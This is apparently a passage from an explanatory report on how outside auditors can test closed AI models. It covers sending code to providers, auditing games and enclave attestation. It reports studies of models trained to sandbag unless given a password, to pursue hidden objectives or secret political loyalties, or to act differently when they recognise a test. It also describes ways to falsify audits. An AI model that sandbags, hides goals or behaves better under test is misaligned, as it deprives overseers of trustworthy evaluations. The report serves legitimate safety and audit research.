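| Input privacy | People can process information that they cannot see | The envelope | The auditor's code uses weights that the auditor never sees; ideally, the provider never sees the test questions | Access |
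| Output privacy | The recipient cannot work back from the result to the hidden inputs | Leaving private details out of the letter | Nobody can use the results to reconstruct the model | Answers |
| Input verification | The recipient can check where the inputs came from, or other facts about them | The signature | The auditor can check which model the code ran on | Model |
| Output verification | The recipient can check how someone processed the inputs | The wax seal | The auditor can check that the approved code ran unaltered | Code |
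| Flow governance | Everyone with a legitimate say has a guarantee that the information will serve its intended use | A safe whose combination only the recipient knows | The provider cannot change or stop the audit on its own | Approval |

The match is loosest for Access. Many input privacy tools can, in theory, run any computation on hidden inputs, but someone must first express the safety question as a computation.

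The theory also explains why OPAL could manage without much verification. Trask and colleagues give the example of a system that uses household electricity meter data to save energy. They think it probably needs no input or output verification, because no party has an incentive to corrupt the data or the computation. OPAL's count of travellers is a similar case. But Trask and colleagues suggest that when research groups compete, a data owner may have to prove that it ran the requested computation and took no shortcuts. The overcharging question and the AI audit resemble this second example, because the data holder stands to gain from a false answer.

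Verification can be difficult to add afterwards, because privacy protections can prevent the necessary checks. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) notes that input and output privacy alone can conflict with a recipient's need to check what she receives. In the overcharging example, the analyst could catch false records by phoning fifty customers and comparing their bills with the operator's data, but the platform is designed partly to stop her from identifying them.

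Trask and colleagues believe that technical tools can ease this conflict by letting an auditor confirm that a test ran correctly while learning only its result. This depends on input privacy tools, and in 2020 they wrote that the field still lacked general-purpose software for using those tools widely. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, from August 2026, presents a test of one of Google's Gemini models as a practical result of work on the framework. But progress has been uneven, and in 2025 Beers and Toner still listed protections against deleted logs and swapped models as possible additions to future versions.

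Input verification poses a further problem in an audit because a provider normally issues the credentials for its own model. A driving licence is convincing because the state issues it, rather than the driver. A provider's signature shows only that the provider vouches for the file, so the auditor also needs evidence connecting the file to the service customers use.

Flow governance is harder still. Trask and colleagues compare it to a safe-deposit box that needs several keys, which protects each key-holder from uses they have not agreed to. But a provider that holds one of the keys can veto questions, and an audit sometimes needs to ask a question the provider opposes. In the deployments Beers and Toner describe, the owners had the right to deny every question. Beers and Toner suggest that legislation could require owners to accept important research, and cite a proposed American law that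 would require social media companies to give internal information to researchers with officially vetted projects. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly designed requirement could shift the balance too far away from the provider and seriously compromise the model's security.

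## Access: which safety questions can be sent as code

The Access premise is easiest to satisfy when the auditor can write her whole program before seeing any results and the program can run without her. It also helps if a number can answer her question, because a provider will release a percentage more readily than ten thousand conversations.

Whether a safety question can be sent as code depends largely on what the program needs to access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed the three-level scale of access that Hurel and colleagues use. The paper treats access to the model separately from information about it, such as its training data and settings. The table sorts audit questions in a similar way and gives a rough judgement of how well each would work as code.

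| What the code reaches | Example of a question | Can the auditor write it in advance? | Can it run unattended? | Is a number enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | How often does the model give usable help with a cyberattack? | Yes | Yes, if software can score the replies | Yes |
| Token probabilities | How likely is the correct answer to a question about handling viruses, even when the model gives another? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
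| Hidden reasoning | How often does the model write that it is probably in a test? | Mostly | Yes, if software can recognise such remarks | Yes, though someone should read examples |
| Activations | Do they indicate that the model has recognised a test when its text does not mention one? | Partly, because the detector needs adjusting to the model | Yes, once the detector works | Seldom |
| Fine-tuning of a copy | Does training on one worked example sharply raise a test score? | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a harmless model for comparison |
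| Training data | Do they include instructions for growing a certain pathogen? | Yes, if the auditor knows what to look for | Yes | Partly, because searches make mistakes |
| Usage logs | In what share of last month's conversations did the model help with a weapon? | Yes | Yes, if software can classify the conversations | Yes |
| Safeguards | How many of 200 known tricks get a forbidden request past the filters? | Yes for known tricks, no for new ones | Yes | Yes |
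| Deployment settings | Which hidden instructions apply to customers? | Yes | Yes | No, someone has to read them |

Audits that use only outputs and token probabilities have the least need for sent code, since an API can supply both. Scoring is often the weak point. A program can mark a multiple-choice test by itself, but judging a long reply requires another language model, which makes mistakes. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) compared such a judge with their own labels on 50 conversations. The judge agreed with their labels on 45, and the other five were all false alarms.

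Usage logs are the closest thing an AI company has to telephone records. Each entry describes a past event in a fixed format, so an OPAL-style function could process them one at a time. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* uses a log as its simple introductory example.

An auditor testing safeguards has to decide whether her code should query the model alone or the whole service. The RUSI paper points out that one model can underpin many systems with different risks, because each adds its own interface, data and safety filters. A program that sends prompts directly to the model would bypass those filters.

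### What auditors find with deeper access

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. Apollo Research's summary of the paper concludes that rigorous evaluation of the most dangerous systems "likely requires white-box techniques". Researchers have since tested this idea with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden fault and another team tries to find it.

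Marks and colleagues ran an early auditing game, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how it was scored, then gave four teams different kinds of access. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Lamerton and Roger add that asking the model about its objective never worked. The game is good evidence that auditors can find a planted objective, but with only one model and four teams, it provides little evidence of how much each kind of access contributed.

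The UK AI Security Institute and its partners made a harder game about sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, did worse than they could on some tests unless the input contained a secret password. The other three were harmless, but one overused double negatives and another switched languages while reasoning, habits their trainers hoped would look suspicious.

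In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that here looked for signs of dishonesty in a model's activations. The testers judged one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and recommended deploying only Cedar.

In the second phase, the testers had 80 more hours and could fine-tune the models. They caught Cedar by training it on a single worked example from a test, after which its scores jumped. They also cleared one of the harmless models, but became less sure about Oak, which they had rightly suspected before. They finished with two correct out of five. Oak was hiding its skill at hacking challenges, and the testers ran out of time to fine-tune it on those. When the researchers did this after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points.

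One team of testers and a few models can't establish how often any method works. The testers also held the weights in both phases, so the two phases compare methods, not kinds of access. Still, the result is encouraging for sent code, because a program can take a worked example, fine-tune a copy of the model, run the test before and after, and return the difference. The main difficulty is false alarms, since the same training raised one harmless model's score on a science test by 10 points. The auditor therefore needs to know how much an honest model would gain.

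Probes fit the arrangement less well. They gave higher scores for dishonesty on Cedar across many tests, but they also responded to double negatives, so the testers did not rely on them. Taylor and colleagues later thought that looking more closely at which tokens set off the probes could have given the testers more confidence. Nobody could have done this if a provider had released only an average score for each model.

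*AuditBench* is a much larger comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, then trained it not to admit the behaviour. An AI agent did the auditing, so the researchers could repeat each audit 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The agent ended every audit with ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right.

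An agent that could only chat with the audited model succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings, had the audited model continue them as plain text, and gave the agent all the results. White-box tools helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models with stronger training against confession they slightly lowered it. One tool, which altered activations to make the model more honest, cut overall success to 22.3%, partly because the model then confessed to faults it did not have.

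This weakens the claim that deeper access makes a better audit but doesn't refute it, because the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late 2026 standards, and often wasted good evidence. In one case, activations pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, which was closely related to the hidden behaviour, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to narrow this gap. They also note that behaviours planted by brief training may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training.

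The best tools in *AuditBench* count as black-box, but they need more control over the model's input than a chat window gives. A provider could give auditors that control without exposing any activations, and this may be the easiest way to improve access.

Some faults rarely appear in outputs. Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, another open-weight model, to encourage users with extreme views to commit harmful acts that would benefit one particular politician. The models did so about 70% of the time when the conditions were right and otherwise behaved normally. Five standard prompting methods found nothing until the auditor knew which politician to ask about, and even then no method worked in more than 17% of attempts.

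The secret was much easier to find in the training data. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate how worrying 100 randomly chosen training conversations were. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, seven conversations got the highest rating, and five of those were poisoned. When only a thirty-second was poisoned, three got the highest rating, and one of those was poisoned. These numbers are small, and a more careful attacker could write data that looks harmless. But a program that reads a training set and lists suspicious entries is easy to write in advance, and one correctly flagged entry is enough to start an investigation.

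Hidden reasoning and activations are also useful because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Deleting speculation about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting it lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. A program could make these edits and count the covert actions, but only if the provider lets it change the reasoning as well as read it.

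A model can also recognise a test without saying so in its output. Anthropic looked for this in its model Mythos Preview, using probes and a tool that turns activations into text. It found unstated awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. Apollo Research, an evaluator asking for more access, has an interest in these figures, though they come from Anthropic's own work. A bigger reason for caution is that the figures depend on the kind of detectors that misled the testers in the sandbagging game.

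*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records a "solidified academic consensus" that deeper access allows more third-party scrutiny. The experiments support this best for access to fine-tuning and training data, which also suit audits where the auditor sends code to the provider. For access to activations, the benefit seems to depend heavily on the auditor's skill and on how much of the evidence she can see.

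### Sending experiments to open models

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) already runs outsiders' code inside large models. It is a computing service developed at Northeastern University with funding from the US National Science Foundation. Researchers write their experiments with a library called NNsight. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two work together.

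The researcher downloads a description of the model's structure, but not its weights. She then writes ordinary Python code that refers to parts of the model by name. In one example, the code sets three neurons in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B to a high value while the model completes the phrase "The truth is the". With this change, the model's next word is something like "lie" instead of "truth".

Before running this code, NNsight records the steps as an intervention graph, which lists the researcher's operations and the points where they connect to the model's own computation. Connections called getters copy values from the model's computation into the experiment, and connections called setters put values from the experiment back into the model. The combined graph cannot contain loops, so every operation has its inputs ready before it runs. NNsight can check on the researcher's computer that the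 sizes and types of the numbers fit, which catches many mistakes before anything reaches the server.

The library then sends the graph to NDIF, where the model is already in memory. The server runs the model's steps and the researcher's steps together and sends back only the values she marked for saving. For example, the server can calculate how much a change shifts the probability of a word and return that one number instead of all the activations.

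The graph format also lets NDIF's users share one running copy of a model, because their experiments do not permanently change it. Garçon, a system Anthropic built for its own staff, instead lets researchers attach any code they like to a model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say this makes sharing a copy unsafe, so each user needs their own, which is expensive. In speed tests on models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters (weights), sending an experiment to NDIF was faster than running it on the researcher's own hardware for those with at least 3 billion.

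NDIF is therefore good evidence that researchers can write most experiments on a model's internals as code to run on someone else's machine. With NNsight, they can run training loops and change weights as well as read activations. But NDIF's users have an easier task than auditors. The models NDIF lists are open, including versions of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, so the host has no weights to hide and no reason to rig the result. Researchers can also develop a method locally on a small model before running the same code on a large one, as NDIF's *The Fabric* recommends.

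Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, hoped that the same standards would later form the basis of safety audits, including audits of closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider this technically feasible, but it would need the companies' cooperation. Closed providers would also have to decide how much of the model's structure to disclose. NNsight users need a description of that structure to write their code, but a provider may regard the number and size of the layers as a trade secret.

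### Searching a closed training set

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, and OpenMined tried the approach on data that the evaluator could not see. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* and a matching post by EleutherAI describe the project. The organisers wanted to find out whether a language model's training set contained information about three biological agents: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, influenza virus and RSV, a common respiratory virus. They chose these fairly harmless agents as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

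EleutherAI hosted the dataset of over 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web text, but the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) had supplied a private collection with a lot of material on the three agents. The evaluator wrote a search program and tested it on mock data. EleutherAI then reviewed the code, with the option of asking for changes, and ran it on the real documents through PySyft. It inspected the results before releasing a summary, and the evaluator never received the documents.

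The program used TF-IDF, a standard method that gives a document a high score for a search term if the term is frequent in that document and rare in the rest of the collection. The search flagged about 60 documents. In the table, precision is the share of flagged documents that were about the agent, and recall is the share of all documents about the agent that the search flagged.

| Search term | Precision | Recall |
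|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| influenza | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| RSV | 0.11 | 0.60 |

The search found some relevant documents for each agent, which was enough to answer yes. A "no" would have been much less convincing, because a search with this recall would have missed a lone RSV document about 40% of the time, and EleutherAI notes that large models can learn from only a few loosely related documents.

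The organisers could calculate these error rates only because they knew which documents were relevant. In a real audit nobody would know this, and an evaluator who received only a count could not tell how well the search had worked. EleutherAI and OpenMined concluded that evaluators must measure how well a method works before they send it. They also suggested that a developer might release a few samples to help the evaluator understand the errors, which would disclose some of the text.

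The project shows that the procedure works between partners who trust each other. EleutherAI deferred the problem of assuring the evaluator that the code ran as agreed and on the promised data.

### A proposed interface for closed models

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, proposes a way to do for closed models what NDIF does for open ones. It targets questions that black-box tests cannot reliably settle, such as whether a model is suppressing an ability or whether hazardous knowledge remains after the provider tried to remove it.

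The model would run on hardware that protects its memory even from the machine's owner. The auditor's code would access the model through an Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, which would provide analytical signals from the model's internal computations but never the raw weights. A separate stage would then control what leaves the system, to limit how much of the model an auditor could extract. The paper describes three ways to set up such a facility, each dividing trust differently between the parties, so that more providers might agree to take part.

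A standard interface would save each auditor from negotiating access from scratch, and a provider could check the interface's security once instead of for every audit. But it would also be less flexible. OpenMined objects to fixed interfaces in general because researchers can ask only the questions that somebody foresaw, and a company would have to keep hiring engineers to add new ones. This objection is serious because the tools in this field change so quickly. For instance, an interface that offered only probe scores would not have supported the tools that did best in *AuditBench*.

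Nobody yet knows how many audit questions the proposed interface could handle. The paper presents the protected hardware as ready for use, but the interface as a design that "requires implementation and empirical validation". *Double Blind Evals* (2026), which reports the later test of a Gemini model, still lists as a next milestone software that runs an auditor's code while hiding the model's architecture.

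### When one answer prompts the next question

Much of an auditor's work is exploratory, and she may not know what she is looking for until she sees something odd. One of the models in *AuditBench* gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. An agent limited to chat rarely noticed this. When the agent had a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the agent saw that many of the invented users said they were from Anthropic. It then compared how the model treated staff of different AI companies, and found the bias in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

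Each step here is easy to write as code, but nobody could have written the comparison before seeing the invented users. If a provider takes a working day to approve each program, an auditor with a week can ask only five questions in a row. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. *Double Blind Evals* names legal agreements and code review, rather than computing power, as the main bottleneck in this sort of testing.

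Providers could reduce the delay by approving a whole family of questions at once and limiting the total information that may leave. Alternatively, an auditor could send a program like the agent in *AuditBench*, which chose each question based on the last answer and finished with ten short guesses. The agent would run behind the firewall, and the auditor would receive only the guesses. The provider would have to approve the agent without being able to predict its questions from its code, and the auditor would have to accept that it misses a lot. Even with the best tool, the *AuditBench* agent failed in 42% of audits.

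### Code that has only met a mock object

A mock object is a good substitute for telephone records because every record has the same fields. An auditor can likewise use a mock model to check that her program runs without crashing. But she can't use it to choose a probe's threshold or which layer to read, since those depend on the real model's activations.

The sandbagging game shows how easily such choices go wrong even when testers have the real model. The testers suspected one harmless model partly because they had compared its probe scores with too small a set of ordinary conversations. On Oak, one of the probes did not work at all, which the testers noticed when they told the model to underperform and the probe's score did not rise. An auditor who cannot be present could build this kind of check into her program, so that it reports a failed probe instead of a meaningless number.

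An auditor can test her method better on a small open-weight model than on a mock object because the model has real activations. She still cannot be sure that the method will work the same way on a closed model, which may be much larger and have a different design.

### Tests that need tools and a network

To test whether a model can break into a computer system, an auditor has to give it a computer to use and something to attack. Her submission therefore includes tools, practice targets and often several programs that communicate with each other. The provider has to review and host all of this. Results can also depend on the computer running the test. Taylor and colleagues excluded a tic-tac-toe test from the game for two of their models because it often timed out and its scores could differ significantly between computers.

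Internet access is even harder to allow, because code that can reach the network could send out the model's secrets. But some tests need it. Taylor and colleagues started with 100 hacking challenges and had to drop 22 that required internet access. A provider could host copies of the necessary websites internally, though this would take work. Otherwise the auditor learns only what the model can do offline, which may be less than it can do for a customer.

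### Questions that no program can answer

Some of the evidence an auditor needs lies outside the provider's systems. OpenMined gives the example of a social media app that shows a teenager a picture. The company knows that she saw it, but code sent to the company cannot reveal that she skipped dinner because of how it made her feel about her body, since the company doesn't have that information. OpenMined suggests combining the company's data with data from other organisations, such as health services, on protected hardware where each can veto any use of its own data. Auditors could then answer more questions, but more parties would have to agree.

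Questions about a company's conduct are harder to turn into code. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose cover a company's safety and security practices as well as its models. An auditor might ask whether managers knew about a worrying test result when they decided to release a model, or whether staff followed the rules on who may copy the weights. A program could count how many people opened the weight files last month, but it could not determine whether they had a good reason, or whether someone had asked a colleague to leave a doubtful result out of a report. To learn that, an auditor has to read documents and talk to the people involved, preferably without their managers present.

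## Verifying which code runs

For the Code premise, OPAL offers open-source algorithms, a log of queries and a signature on each answer. But software on the operator's own servers produces both the log and the signature. A dishonest operator can run a different function, log the approved one and sign the result, and everything the analyst can check will look right.

Asking for a hash of the running program would not help, because the operator's software calculates the hash and could report the expected one regardless of what is running. An AI auditor therefore needs evidence from a part of the machine that the provider does not control, even though the provider owns or rents the machine. Enclaves are the main attempt to provide this evidence.

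### How an enclave proves what it loaded

An enclave is a hardware-protected part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner cannot read. On recent AMD and Intel server processors, an enclave can be a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a real one with others. The hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, can ordinarily read and change anything inside them. AMD designed its enclave technology, SEV-SNP, to withstand even a hostile hypervisor. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the company Confidential.ai, explains the technology in detail. Intel's equivalent, TDX, works on similar principles.

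The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. In AMD's design, a small separate processor on the same chip handles these secrets, and the main processor cores cannot read them.

Whenever an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave puts in memory. The hypervisor controls when the enclave runs and which memory it gets, but can read only encrypted data. If the hypervisor swaps one piece of memory for another or restores an old version, the hardware raises an error that the enclave can catch.

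Before the enclave's software runs, the chip measures it, which means hashing it piece by piece. AMD's chips update a running hash for every page (a small block of memory) that they load:

`new hash = SHA-384(old hash, hash of the page, its address, its type, its permissions)`

SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Because each step includes the previous result, the final hash depends on every byte of the measured pages and the order in which they were loaded. In a typical launch, the measurement covers the start-up firmware, the core of the operating system with its initial files and settings, and the processor's starting state. It excludes anything the enclave loads later from a disk or network. Each layer of software therefore has to hash the next one before starting it, or the evaluation program may not be measured.

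On request, the chip then produces an attestation, a signed report of what the enclave has loaded. The report contains the final hash, the version of the chip's firmware and 64 bytes that the enclave's software can fill. The auditor sends a nonce, a random number she has never used before, and the enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys. The enclave then fills the 64 bytes with a hash of the nonce and the public key. The nonce lets the auditor check that the provider is not replaying an old report, and only this enclave can read what she encrypts with the public key.

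She still has to know which hash to expect. For this she needs a reproducible build, which anyone can recreate bit for bit from the source code. Without one, she would know that the enclave had loaded some fixed program, but not which one. Ordinary software often isn't reproducible, because a timestamp inside the finished file or a different version of one small component can change the hash. If the build is reproducible, she can compile the source and compare the hashes herself, or leave this to someone she trusts. As *Double Blind Evals* points out, one honest person who rebuilds the software and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

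### One changed line

Suppose an auditor has 2,000 secret questions about growing dangerous viruses. Her program puts each question to the model and passes the reply to a scoring function. She and the provider have agreed on the source code, which includes this line:

`if gives_usable_help(reply):`

She builds the enclave's software, including her program, and gets a hash that begins with b41e. Before loading the program, somebody at the provider changes the line:

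`if gives_usable_help(reply[:50]):`

The scoring function now receives only the first 50 characters of each reply. Harmful replies may well begin with a polite sentence, so a model that gives usable help on 120 questions (6%) might score close to zero.

The chip hashes the altered software and gets a value that begins with 93fa. When the auditor sends her nonce, she receives a report with a valid signature, the right nonce and the wrong hash. Her software stops there, and she never sends the questions.

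The provider has few ways around this. Changing 93fa to b41e in the report would invalidate the signature, and a genuine report from last week would contain the wrong nonce. The provider could get a good report from an honest enclave and then try to receive the questions on another machine, but the auditor encrypts them so that only the honest enclave can decrypt them. The provider can still refuse to run the program or switch the enclave off halfway, because nothing guarantees that an enclave will keep running.

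She cannot tell from the mismatch which line changed, or whether anyone meant harm. A forgotten timestamp would produce the same result, so she should probably start by asking for the provider's build files and comparing them with her own.

With PySyft, each side uploads its code after the enclave has started, and PySyft runs it only when both have approved. The launch hash therefore covers PySyft but not the uploaded code, so the auditor relies on PySyft to run exactly what she approved. She can read PySyft's source code, but it is one more layer of software she has to trust.

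### Why the right hash is not enough

A hash identifies software but doesn't show that it is harmless. If the agreed code contains an unnoticed backdoor, the chip will still sign an accurate hash of it. With closed-source software, the auditor can confirm that the provider loaded a particular file, but not that the file does what the provider claims. The hash also describes the enclave only as it started, so it won't reveal whether someone later broke in through a flaw.

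*Double Blind Evals* gives the example of an enclave whose operating system permits remote login. An administrator could obtain a valid report, log in afterwards and change the evaluation code. Builders of enclave software therefore disable many ordinary features, including remote login, the keyboard and the screen, and restrict what applications can send out.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a security guarantee to hold. For an AI audit in an enclave, it includes the chip and its firmware, the operating system, the software that starts and isolates programs, and the evaluation program itself. Few auditors have the staff to read an entire operating system, so they will have to rely on other people's reviews of the widely used parts and concentrate on what the provider has added or changed.

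### When both sides hide their code

An auditor can't check a hash against source code she isn't allowed to see. A provider may want to hide its inference code because it reveals the model's design, and an auditor may want to hide how she scores the replies.

*Double Blind Evals* proposes letting each side black out parts of its code. A program called syft-restrict then checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. This is possible because secret code consists mostly of small operations that are not secret. Inference code, for example, can consist almost entirely of calls to PyTorch or JAX, two open-source machine learning libraries. The order of the calls may be valuable, but disclosing that a model adds two lists of numbers reveals no secret.

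If every function on the list only does local calculations and cannot send data over a network or write it somewhere from which it might leave, the hidden code cannot send data out either. The auditor can then let a provider's hidden code process her questions with much less fear that it will pass them on. The same guarantee protects a provider that lets an auditor's hidden code process its weights.

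This protects secrets but does little to establish that the result is true. A provider could falsify a test using only additions and multiplications from the approved list. Its hidden code could look for inputs that resemble test questions and raise the probability of a refusal on those inputs. The auditor would have to detect this some other way, for instance by comparing the model's answers in the enclave with those that customers receive.

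Hidden code can also pass information through the channels that remain open. An auditor's scoring code could, in principle, encode something about the weights in the scores it is allowed to return. Timing is another channel. Asad and colleagues note that the hypervisor can measure how long an enclave's operations take. If hidden inference code ran slightly slower on certain topics, whoever controls the hypervisor might learn something about the questions.

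The method also requires the provider to write its inference code with functions that both sides can inspect. In the pilot with a Gemini model, Google judged this too large an engineering task, and some of its code remained outside the check.

### Attestable audits and their cost

In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the auditor agrees her test questions and secret code with a regulator, so the provider never has to read them. This is simpler than an approved list, but the regulator must be able to review the code, and the provider has to trust that review.

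The auditor and the provider each check the enclave's report, then encrypt their material with the enclave's public key and send it in. The enclave runs the audit code in a sandbox, which keeps the code and the model from interfering with the surrounding software, and releases a single aggregate result. It also publishes an attestation that links the result to hashes of the model, the audit code and the questions, so anyone can later confirm that this combination produced the score. The same design is meant to let customers check that they are using the audited model.

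The four University of Cambridge researchers built a prototype with Nitro Enclaves, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) product. They tested an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies, with 500 prompts for each. They had to run the model on an ordinary processor instead of a GPU, the usual chip for language models. Because memory was limited, they also had to quantise the model, storing each weight less precisely, in four bits.

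| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores on a smaller machine | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores on the same type of machine | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, model not quantised | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10% when the number of cores was the same. It cost roughly twice as much because it needed a larger machine. The lack of a GPU had a much larger effect. Going by the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives a figure of 21.7, but this matches the ordinary processor without an enclave. If each of the auditor's 2,000 questions produced a 500-token reply, the prototype would need more than six days to write the replies, and the GPU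 less than an hour and a half.

These overheads are already out of date for models that fit on one GPU. Schnabl and colleagues thought an enclave with a suitable GPU might bring the overhead down to a factor of five. *Double Blind Evals*, which used Nvidia's H100, puts it below 5%, although that number comes from Nvidia itself. Larger models are harder because they need many GPUs working together. *Double Blind Evals* lists clusters of protected GPUs as a next step.

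Quantising is a more awkward problem than cost because it changes the model under test. The quantised model scored 7.5 points lower on general knowledge than the full one, though the two gave toxic replies at similar rates (2.4% and 2.6%). In the Cambridge design, an enclave quantises the full model and attests that the quantised version came from it. This rules out a substituted model, but the quantised version may still behave differently, which could matter a good deal when testing for a dangerous ability.

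### Trusting the chip maker

All of these checks depend on trusting the company that made the chip. AMD or Intel could certify a key while keeping a copy of its secret part, and reports forged with that key would pass every check. *Double Blind Evals* argues that cheating would therefore require the chip maker and the company running the computers to collude. In most audits it is reasonable to assume they won't, since a chip maker sells to many customers and has little to gain from helping one AI company. With Nitro, however, Amazon supplies both the protected hardware and the data centre, so cheating in an audit of one of Amazon's own models would not require a second company.

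An auditor could repeat the test on enclaves from several manufacturers. This would make the result more credible, because people could choose which manufacturer's attestation to believe. But Schnabl and colleagues note that a single broken enclave would be enough to leak the weights or the questions.

The auditor also can't rebuild the lowest layers of software, because the processor's microcode, which controls how it carries out instructions, and the security processor's firmware are closed source. *Double Blind Evals* gives two reasons to worry less about these layers. The microcode and firmware are the same for every customer, so a provider cannot prepare a special version for one auditor. The chip's signing key also depends on the firmware version, which is supposed to prevent a machine with old, vulnerable firmware from appearing up to date.

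AMD's first SEV-SNP chips, the EPYC 7003 series (code-named Milan), are an exception to the second point. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the secret from which these chips derive their signing keys. Someone with that secret can forge a report for any firmware version. AMD replied that it saw no need for action because the attack depended on an older flaw that it had already disclosed. That won't reassure an auditor much, because a provider could still use the attack to forge a report. However, AMD's certificates differ between chip generations, so she can refuse reports from Milan chips.

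### Published attacks on enclaves

Milan's weakness is one of several that researchers made public in 2025 and 2026. The Belgian university KU Leuven (2025) announced an attack called Battering RAM. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), first released in October 2025, describes attacks on newer Intel and AMD machines. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes a way into AMD's enclaves without physical access to the machine.

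| Attack | Access it needs | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Physical access to the server's motherboard | Secrecy and integrity of the enclave's memory |
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the operating system | Secrecy of memory on Intel and AMD; attestation on Intel |
| Fabricked | Control of the hypervisor and start-up firmware | Secrecy, integrity and attestation on AMD |
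| Extraction of Milan's root secret | Control of the host's software and stored firmware | Attestation on AMD's first SEV-SNP chips |

TEE.fail is especially relevant to AI. The attack uses equipment that costs less than $1,000, and the researchers describe it as within reach of hobbyists. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, which also let them defeat the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs in two applications, one of them a front end for a language model. They could present a report from a GPU in a different computer as their own and run the work without any protection.

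The manufacturers mostly declined to fix the physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no measures against TEE.fail, because SEV-SNP is not designed to stop attackers with physical access. AMD takes the same position on what appears to be Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) treats both attacks as out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that no update can change how its current processors encrypt memory, so the weakness will remain for as long as those processors are in use.

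AMD is not entirely consistent about this. In December 2025 it released fixes for another physical attack that might have let an intruder run code on the security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the fixes as an extra layer of defence against an attack outside the threat model.

AMD did accept Fabricked as a vulnerability. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists released and planned fixes for the affected products. It mentions only a risk to integrity, but Schlüter and colleagues also read protected memory and forged attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack worked every time.

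A fix also comes too late for past audits. Schlüter and colleagues reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025, and the public learned of it in April 2026. A provider that had discovered the flaw independently could have forged reports on the affected chips throughout those months, and an auditor who did everything right would have accepted them. Nothing in the published work suggests that anyone did this. Still, an auditor would be wise to record which chips and firmware versions she relied on, so that she knows which results to doubt when the next attack appears.

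People disagree about what the physical attacks show. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier answers the manufacturers' defence by saying that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Asad and colleagues think the attacks confirm that manufacturers were right to leave physical access out of their promises. The manufacturers stated this limit in advance, so they have not broken a promise. But Schneier's complaint is fair for anyone who wants an enclave to protect against the machine's owner, which is the main reason an auditor would want one.

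### When the provider owns the building

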